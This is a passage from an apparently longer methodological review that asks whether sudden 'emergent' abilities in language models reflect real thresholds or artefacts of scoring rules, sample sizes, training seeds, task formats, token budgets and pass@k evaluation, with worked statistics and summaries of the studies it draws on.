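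The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems unless we know what share of all BIG-bench results use those two rules, since a rule that most tasks use will also account for most of the jumps. The count of five rules also depends on a strict criterion based on an emergence score, which is the total change in performance divided by the typical change from one model size to the next. Berti and colleagues report that only emergence scores above 100 counted. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though many people would call the last step a jump.

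For the third test, the researchers tried to make abilities seem sudden in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly. A scoring rule alone can therefore make an ability look sudden, but checking whether it did so in a particular language model requires that model's data.

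The paper says that language models may have emergent abilities and calls only some of the reported ones mirages. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Some abilities jump even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list several from earlier work, including French-to-English translation. The translation evidence is weak because it comes from BLEU, which compares sequences of up to four words with a reference translation and multiplies the results. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score, so researchers have to check how a scoring rule behaves before using it as evidence for either side.

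### A tipping point in the training loss

The most detailed reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, keeping the training text, tokenization and basic architecture the same. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text. This gave them far more closely spaced measurements than four sizes of GPT-3.

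Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the task sets, performance improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

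Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The tipping point stayed at a loss of about 2.2 on both measures. The Brier score improved before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement involved no knowledge of the subjects.

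Du and colleagues compare two models that ignore the question. One gives 25% to each of four options and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The other always puts 100% on option A. If the right answers are evenly spread, it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that changed gradually from the second pattern to the first would halve its Brier score without learning any answers. Only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing, and the models tested reached them only after the tipping point. Du and colleagues think the same mistake affects the LaMDA test. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided each score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks they showed.

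Du and colleagues therefore redefine emergence. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In symbols, with performance adjusted so that guessing counts as 0:

- performance = 0 if the loss is at or above the threshold η
- performance = f(loss) if the loss is below η, where f rises as the loss falls

For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls as model size grows, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. A smaller model trained on more or better text can also reach the loss threshold. This helps explain why LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, despite using less training compute.

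This is good evidence that an ability can be absent and then present, but weaker evidence that it appears suddenly, because performance climbed gradually after the tipping point instead of jumping. Du and colleagues also applied the continuous measures only to the multiple-choice exams. They kept all-or-nothing scoring for the mathematics problems, which take several steps and are where the p^L argument applies most directly. The definition is also hard to apply to today's comparisons between generations, because losses on different training texts or with different tokens are not comparable. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on the task.

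### Probability among the wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how the model's raw probabilities on each question became a final score. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write. The scorer converts this to a probability, discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

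The score on a multiple-choice question depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on how much it gives the right one. Suppose the model gives 40% to the right option of four. If the wrong options get 20% each, the answer counts as right. If one wrong option gets the full remaining 60%, the answer counts as wrong.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and accuracy was even less predictable. The Brier score was little better, because it uses the same rescaled probabilities and so still depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. These results qualify the 2023 paper's advice to use the Brier score as a continuous alternative that avoids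 accuracy's threshold.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them can become more probable than the right answer. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, but they did not show that this works.

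Du and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models at first gave more probability to both right and wrong options, and the two probabilities diverged only late in training. The probability of the right answer can therefore rise smoothly while a model gets no better at telling it from the alternatives, which is the ability a multiple-choice test is supposed to measure. This makes it harder to dismiss a jump in accuracy as an artefact of the scoring.

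### Which score matters?

Wei's point about exactly right results holds for many users, who can't do much with a payroll program that has one wrong line. An attacker who needs six steps to reach a server usually gains little from five, unless someone else can supply the sixth. In tests on simulated computer networks, evaluators can give partial credit by counting steps, or score all-or-nothing by counting completed attacks.

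*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the choice of metric can also create an apparent trend towards convergence or divergence between models, and concludes that an analyst must decide whether the metric is appropriate. An all-or-nothing score is appropriate for someone who depends on completed tasks, and a sudden rise in it is a real change in what they can use the model for, even if the model's underlying skill rose slowly. Partial credit is better for someone who wants to see the change coming.

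Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show how small improvements in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p). When s is 50%, that is 69 steps if p is 99%, 138 if it is 99.5% and 693 if it is 99.9%. Halving the error rate about doubles the length of task, even though p has less room to improve each time.

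When an ability seems to arrive also depends on how reliable it has to be. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that agents complete half the time, and found that this length doubled every 207 days. For 80% success, the length doubled every 204 days, but the tasks were four to six times shorter. At that pace, agents would reach 80% success on a task about 13 to 17 months after reaching 50%. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% tasks would be only about three times shorter, which is another sign that the simple formula does not describe the data exactly.

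### Later evidence of abrupt changes

More recent experiments have looked for abrupt changes using scores without thresholds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous counterpart to exact matching, the loss on the worst-predicted token in the answer. Small networks that learned addition from different random starting points still fell into separate groups of good and bad performers. Berti and colleagues also describe work by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from a small set of invented biographies mixed into a large body of web text. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies, and the transitions also appeared in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of the text that small models produced during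 training.

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared 1,186 finished models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six others, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. This is useful evidence against a size threshold shared by all models, but pooling models from many developers would also blur a jump that occurred at a different size in each family. Some thresholds also fade when researchers give every model the same training on the test task, so unequal training can make an ability seem sudden, separately from the scoring rule.

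*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases of sudden ability but not all, which is a fair reading of the evidence. But the abrupt changes that still appear under continuous scoring come mostly from small networks or single training runs, and they don't show that any particular jump between two commercial models was abrupt in the same sense. The review also leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the mechanisms inside a model.

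### Reporting partial credit and full success together

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing both kinds of score for the same outputs. For tasks with several steps, they can report the share of tasks completed, the share of steps done correctly and the number of attempts. They should choose the partial-credit rule before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards can create or remove a jump. Each score also needs its own guessing baseline, such as 25% for accuracy and 0.75 for the Brier score on four-option questions. For open models, researchers can also report the probabilities the model gives to the right and wrong answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

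The two scores are most informative together. Suppose an older model gets 95% of the steps right on 50-step tasks but completes none of 40 tasks. The expected number of successes under the formula is about three, and there would be none only about 4% of the time. A researcher should then suspect something other than scattered slips, such as the model becoming less reliable as a task goes on, or one step that it can never do.

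An average over steps would hide a single step that the model always fails. A model that always fails the same step of 50 has a step accuracy of 98%. Raising that to the 50th power gives a 36% chance of completing the task, but the model will never complete it. The report should therefore list the step at which each attempt failed. If the failures are scattered across steps, the newer model may only be more reliable. If the older model's failures all occur at one step, a researcher can supply the correct result for that step and see whether the model completes the rest.

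## How many runs, models and training seeds does the claim need?

A score of zero does not show that a model's success rate is zero. It only rules out high rates, and how high depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

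(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. For samples above about 30, the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
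|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few attempts |
| 8 | 31% | too few attempts |
| 42 | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A model with a true success rate of 31% will therefore fail all eight attempts in about one of every twenty such tests. The row for 42 attempts applies to most of the older models in Yuan and colleagues' robot tests. Any one of them could still have an average success rate of 6.9%, not far below the 8.06% that Qwen3.8-27B scored. The bound holds for the average even if some tasks are harder than others, but it provides almost no information about any particular task, because the model attempted each one only once.

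The calculation also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of attempts in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, notes that deciding when to stop based on the results requires a different method. Related test items can also invalidate the bound. Fifty attempts at five tasks are not fifty independent tests of a general skill, because the model may fail every attempt at a task for the same reason.

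A difference between two models needs its own test. Suppose the older model fails all eight attempts and the newer one succeeds in two of eight. If the models were equally good and two of the sixteen attempts succeeded, both successes would come from the newer model 23% of the time. The newer model would need four successes to bring the chance of such a one-sided split below 5%.

### Measuring very low success rates

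A model that scores zero on a test may have a small but measurable success rate when given enough attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that small models score zero on many tests because the tests are too coarse to detect low success rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* describes their method, PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are right or until it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 samples. The estimated success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of samples.

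Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on programming problems, questions about dates and a game of naming films from emoji. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. The researchers used the smaller models' results to predict that the largest model in one series would solve 5.987% of the programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. Their prediction for the emoji game was 19% too high.

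The method works only where guessing almost never succeeds, so it cannot be used on multiple-choice tests. Even with up to 100,000 samples per question, the smallest models still scored zero on three of eight further tasks, which asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On the other five, success rose faster with model size than Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's formula for accuracy allows. Hu and colleagues prove that dividing a task into steps that each follow this formula would slow the growth, so an all-or-nothing score over several steps cannot explain the acceleration.

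The success rate on these tasks climbs steadily with model size, which luck alone does not easily explain, so "absent in smaller models" describes the tasks poorly. Still, few people would call one success in 100,000 an ability, and a short answer can be right by luck. Measuring such low rates is rarely affordable for agents. Yuan and colleagues report a price of about one dollar per attempt for one robot-control model, so 300 attempts would cost about $300 and 100,000 would cost about $100,000.

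### Why interactions need so much data

To claim that a harness helps newer models more than older ones, a researcher has to estimate the interaction, which combines the chance errors of four scores. The standard error is the typical size of such an error. For a success rate p measured on n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 5 percentage points for 100 questions and a rate near 50%. Independent errors add as squares:

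- one score: 5 points
- difference between two scores: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points
- interaction between four scores: √(4 × 5²) = 10 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an observed interaction has to be about 20 points for the interval to exclude zero. If the true interaction is 20 points, the study will detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 questions per cell, and detecting a 10-point interaction at the same rate takes about 780. Wu and colleagues' 4-point interaction, measured on 50 tasks per cell, has a standard error of roughly 11 points if the four scores are treated as independent.

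In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) compares a method's average gain across two groups with the interaction, which is the difference between the groups' gains. The interaction estimate has twice the standard error. If the interaction is half as large as the average gain, which Gelman considers a reasonable default, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 4² = 16 times as much data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average gain then has a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. The few studies that detect it will report more than three times its true size on average.

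It is much easier to show that a harness helps only the newer model than to show that it helps both models but helps the newer one somewhat more. If a harness adds 40 points to the newer model's score and nothing to the older one's, the average gain is 20 points and the interaction is 40. By Gelman's calculation, detecting either one takes the same amount of data.

Researchers often test each model's gain separately instead of testing the difference between the gains, a fallacy that Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes in psychology. For example, with 100 questions per cell, a gain of 15 points for the newer model is statistically significant and a gain of 8 points for the older model is not. The difference between the gains (the interaction) is 7 points with a standard error of 10, so the data are compatible with equal gains and don't establish that only the newer model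 benefits.

### Paired questions, related questions and small tests

Giving every model the same questions makes comparisons more precise, provided the analysis uses the result for each question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and then averaging the differences. Because models tend to find the same questions hard, part of the error cancels:

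SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

If two scores each have a standard error of 5 points and their correlation is 0.5, accounting for the correlation reduces the standard error of their difference from 7 points to 5. If all four cells of an interaction are correlated to that degree, its standard error falls from 10 points to 7. The reduction takes no extra runs, but calculating it requires the result for every question, so readers can't do it for a paper that publishes only averages.

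More runs per question average out the variation in a model's answers to the same question, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 with ten, and more runs would lower it only a little further. If the claim concerns only those 198 questions, however, the choice of questions does not matter, and enough runs can settle the claim.

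Questions also come in groups, such as several about one passage or several versions of one robot task. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Many evaluations may not account for such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

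The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on the small tests that are common for agents. With no successes, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the true success rate is certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

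They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian interval that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. For zero successes in eight attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 32%, and the Bayesian interval from about 0% to 34%. The exact two-sided interval goes up to 37%, higher than the 31% in the table, because it leaves half of its 5% error for the lower end. For small tests with grouped questions, the only method that worked in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues was a Bayesian model that included the groups. Miller's simpler formulas are adequate for tests with many independent groups, which a set of 42 robot tasks does not have.

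### Luck in training

Testing one trained model thousands of times can establish what it does, but can't show that its size or generation is the reason. The model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data both depend on a number called the seed, and training with a different seed can produce a model with different skills.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size that differed only in seed. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups: those that could do the longer sums and those that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the share that exceeded 20% accuracy rose gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. The researchers could draw either a smooth curve or a sudden one from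 the same experiment by choosing among the seeds.

This can easily happen. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises evenly over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a developer trains one model of each size. In 57% of such series, every model below some size will lack the skill and every model above it will have it. The apparent threshold will vary between series.

These experiments are consistent with some thresholds being real. In a similar counting task, single-layer networks never managed sequences much longer than those in training, however wide they were. Each size was trained with 250 seeds, so this is good evidence of a real limit. In the addition task, some networks abruptly began to succeed at three layers, but most networks of that size still failed. A researcher who trained only one network per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

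To test larger models, Rosie Zhao and colleagues randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored about 25% or higher. The split therefore reflected use of the answer format more than knowledge of the subjects. Also, retraining parts of a finished model only approximates training it again from the start.

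How much the training seed matters can depend on the task. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was mostly consistent between seeds, with only two outliers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 50 models on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while others of the same size did. All ten models with 160 million parameters succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. The point in training when a model learned the task varied with the seed, and the probability of the right answer rose sharply at that point.

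Both results can be true because a benchmark average combines many skills, and a model that misses one skill under a given seed may learn another. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy often disagreed on individual questions. Similarly, in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the general average varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, while a training method's effect on one grammar test ranged from negative to positive. Some skills are more consistent, however. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that one mechanism for copying earlier text formed at nearly the same point in training with each of three seeds.

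It is unknown how much seeds matter for the largest models, because nobody outside the companies can retrain them and the experiments with many seeds used far smaller models. The bound for zero successes gives a rough idea of how many runs a claim about size would need. If ten training runs at one size all lack a skill, up to 26% of runs at that size could still acquire it. With only one run, the figure is 95%. A comparison of two commercial models can therefore show that one has an ability the other lacks, but not whether the older recipe would have produced that ability in another training run.

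### Too few models and too many tasks

Gaps between the models tested can make a gradual improvement look like a threshold, even without random variation between training runs. For example, seven models of increasing size might score 2, 3, 4, 12, 30, 48 and 60%. If the developer releases only the first three and the last, the scores jump from 4% to 60%. The emergence score that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used is 5.7 for all seven models and 58 for the four released.

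Searching many tasks for striking results adds another bias. If two models both have a true success rate of 30% on each of 200 tasks, with 20 questions per task, the newer model will beat the older one by at least 30 points on about six tasks by chance alone. A paper that shows only those six will seem to have found six new abilities. The same bias arises when researchers try many pairs of models, prompts or subsets of questions and report the combination with the largest interaction.

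The remedy is to use the first set of results only to choose the tasks, then test the same models on new questions of the same kind. In this example, the average gap on the six tasks would fall to about zero. But new questions cannot correct for a lucky training run, because the models are still the same. Correcting for that requires new training runs or, if those aren't possible, several independently trained models on each side of the supposed threshold.

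## Would older models succeed if they were tested differently?

An older model can fail a test repeatedly and still have the ability the test is meant to measure, because passing also requires it to understand the instructions, write the answer in the expected form and finish within the budget.

A model can fail a test despite having the ability, so a failure is usually weaker evidence than a success. Suppose models with an ability pass a test half the time, while models without it pass 2% of the time by luck. A pass is then 25 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it, but a failure is only about twice as likely from a model without it (98% against 50%). If guessing succeeds 25% of the time, a pass is only twice as likely from a model with the ability, so a success is much weaker evidence than before.

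### Harder formats penalise weaker models more

Psychologists have the same problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties that are unrelated to the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether task demands also reduce language models' performance, and whether they affect weaker models more. Reducing task demands does not make the tested skill itself easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand for reading.

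Hu and Frank first compared production, where the model writes the answer, with forced choice, where the researcher calculates the probability the model gives to each of several listed answers and counts the most probable one as its choice. They tested analogical reasoning with digit puzzles and reflective reasoning with trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. They then compared asking the model questions about language with measuring its probabilities directly. The tasks for this comparison were predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

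One of the grammar items pairs "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". For the direct measurement, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences and counted the item as correct if the grammatical one was more probable. They also showed the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was more grammatically correct. They compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the reply, repeated this with the sentences swapped, and averaged the two results. A model might assign a far higher probability to "that chair" than to "that chairs" and still favour the reply "1" in either order. It would pass the direct measurement but score 50% on the question, no better than guessing.

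They tested 13 open models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no post-training. To see the effect of training time, they also tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. The p-values in the table give the probability of an interaction at least as large as the one observed if the gap between formats did not depend on model size or training time.

| Ability | Harder format | Easier format | Gap shrinks with size? | Gap shrinks with training? |
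|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Writing the answer | Forced choice | Yes (p = 0.009) | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| Reflective reasoning | Writing the answer | Forced choice | Not significant | Not tested |
| Word prediction | Question about the text | Probability of the word | Yes (p = 0.005) | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Grammar | Question about two sentences | Probability of each sentence | Yes (p = 0.046) | Not tested |

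The harder format therefore penalised smaller and less trained models more on three of the four abilities, although the grammar result is borderline. In the Pythia models, however, the gap between production and forced choice stayed about the same at every size, and on the grammar question the Pythia and OLMo models were barely above chance at any size.

Changing the measurement scale may remove some of these interactions, but that hardly matters for a claim about a threshold. A model that scores at chance on the grammar question but well above chance on the direct measurement knows some grammar, whichever scale is used. A researcher who used only the question would conclude that this knowledge first appears in larger models than it actually does.

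Easier formats can also make a weak model look better than it is. On the trick questions, the smallest models assigned slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the obvious wrong one, but much more to odd answers that were not on the list. Forced choice gave them credit for what was hardly reflection. Researchers should therefore also look at what a model writes when it can answer freely. For many commercial models this is the only option, because developers often don't provide the access needed to measure probabilities directly.

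### Ambiguous questions

Working out what the questioner means can also be a task demand. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added an irrelevant statement to school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell sharply in every model they tested, with GPT-4o dropping from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

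In March 2026, other researchers reran the test on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and on two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so they had Opus 4.6 write new ones, which produced almost the same drop. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every problem in which a sensible reader might think the added statement mattered. For example, a statement that some of a basketball player's three-point shots later counted as two-pointers plausibly changes the total, but a statement about unpaid leave in an earlier month does not change a later month's pay. Only 117 of 945 problems remained, and on those the models lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

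GPT-4o's result matters most because the same model had seemed to fail in 2024. Anyone who compared its original score with a newer model's score on clearer problems would have credited the newer model with an ability that GPT-4o already had. The rerun used 117 problems, which is too few to rule out a drop of a few points but enough to rule out one of 30. A language model also chose which problems to keep, and it may have favoured problems that are easy for language models. But a second model, Opus 4.6, kept about three times as many problems, and the drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero.

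### Larger budgets

An agent works on a task in turns, issuing a command and reading the result in each one, and evaluators usually stop it after a fixed number of turns or tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular raised those limits on some of their private hacking tasks. They tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns.

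Both older and newer models solved substantially more with the larger budgets, though the newer models gained more. The usual limits had therefore hidden some of what the older models could do. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. An average run at AISI's limit still cost only about $10. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate exact success rates and could not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

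Researchers from AISI covered more subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5. The benefit of a larger token budget varied widely between benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a limit of 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points. A small budget is therefore more likely to explain a low score on some benchmarks than on others.

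A curve of score against token budget is more informative than any single score. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models mostly kept improving as the budget grew. If an older model stops improving well before the limit, running out of tokens cannot explain its remaining failures. Such a plateau is much better evidence that the model lacks an ability than a low score at a small budget, although a different harness might still raise its score.

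Small token budgets also distort comparisons because they cut off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimated the task length, in human working time, at which models complete 80% of hacking tasks. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models at the time, it rose from about 2 hours to 14.

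The larger budget widened the gap between these models in hours, from 1 hour 20 minutes to 10 hours, but hardly changed it as a ratio, from 3 to 3.5. However, AISI's trend for all leading models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A task length that doubled every five months at the small budget would double about every three at the large one. An experiment with a larger budget can thus show both that older models can do a task they seemed incapable of and that newer models have a bigger lead than smaller budgets suggested. This lead is an average, and the newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

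### More attempts

Researchers can also let a model try again and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a benchmark is the average over its questions. In practice, researchers make n attempts, which must be at least k, count the c correct ones and use this estimate:

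pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no right answer.

A model that is far behind on the first attempt can be ahead after many attempts. Suppose a test has 100 problems. Before further training, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. After the training, it has a 60% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and never solves the other 40.

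| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 36% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 128 | 80% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Developers use this method to produce models that reason at length before answering. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after this training. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but on every benchmark the original versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model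 was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but added no new ones and put some out of reach. As one model's training continued, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised its score at every number of attempts. These comparisons are between versions of one model, not successive generations, but a new generation whose main change was more reinforcement learning could show the same pattern.

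This is plausible because the training reinforces successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model rarely finds the right approach to a problem, training may commit it to a wrong one before it makes a successful attempt.

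The main objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. If a question has 30 possible answers, guessing gets it right within 100 attempts 97% of the time. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a probability task whose test answers took only 30 values, on which an untrained model reached a perfect score after 8,192 attempts. They prefer to count the problems that a model solves in at least a certain share of its attempts. On mathematics problems unlike those in training, the original model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After a common form of reinforcement learning, those figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

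Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the original model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, got a different result when they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. On two years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts, though it showed no gain on Minerva. They used a small language model to check the reasoning several times, and read some of the hardest cases themselves.

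Other results depend on the model and the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its untrained version at every number of attempts on AIME, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not. Training also let both models solve logic puzzles they could not solve before. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

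This evidence shows that one failed attempt is a poor reason to say that an older model can't solve a problem, especially if the researcher recorded only the model's most likely answer. It cannot show that reinforcement learning never adds abilities, because most of it comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Examples in the prompt

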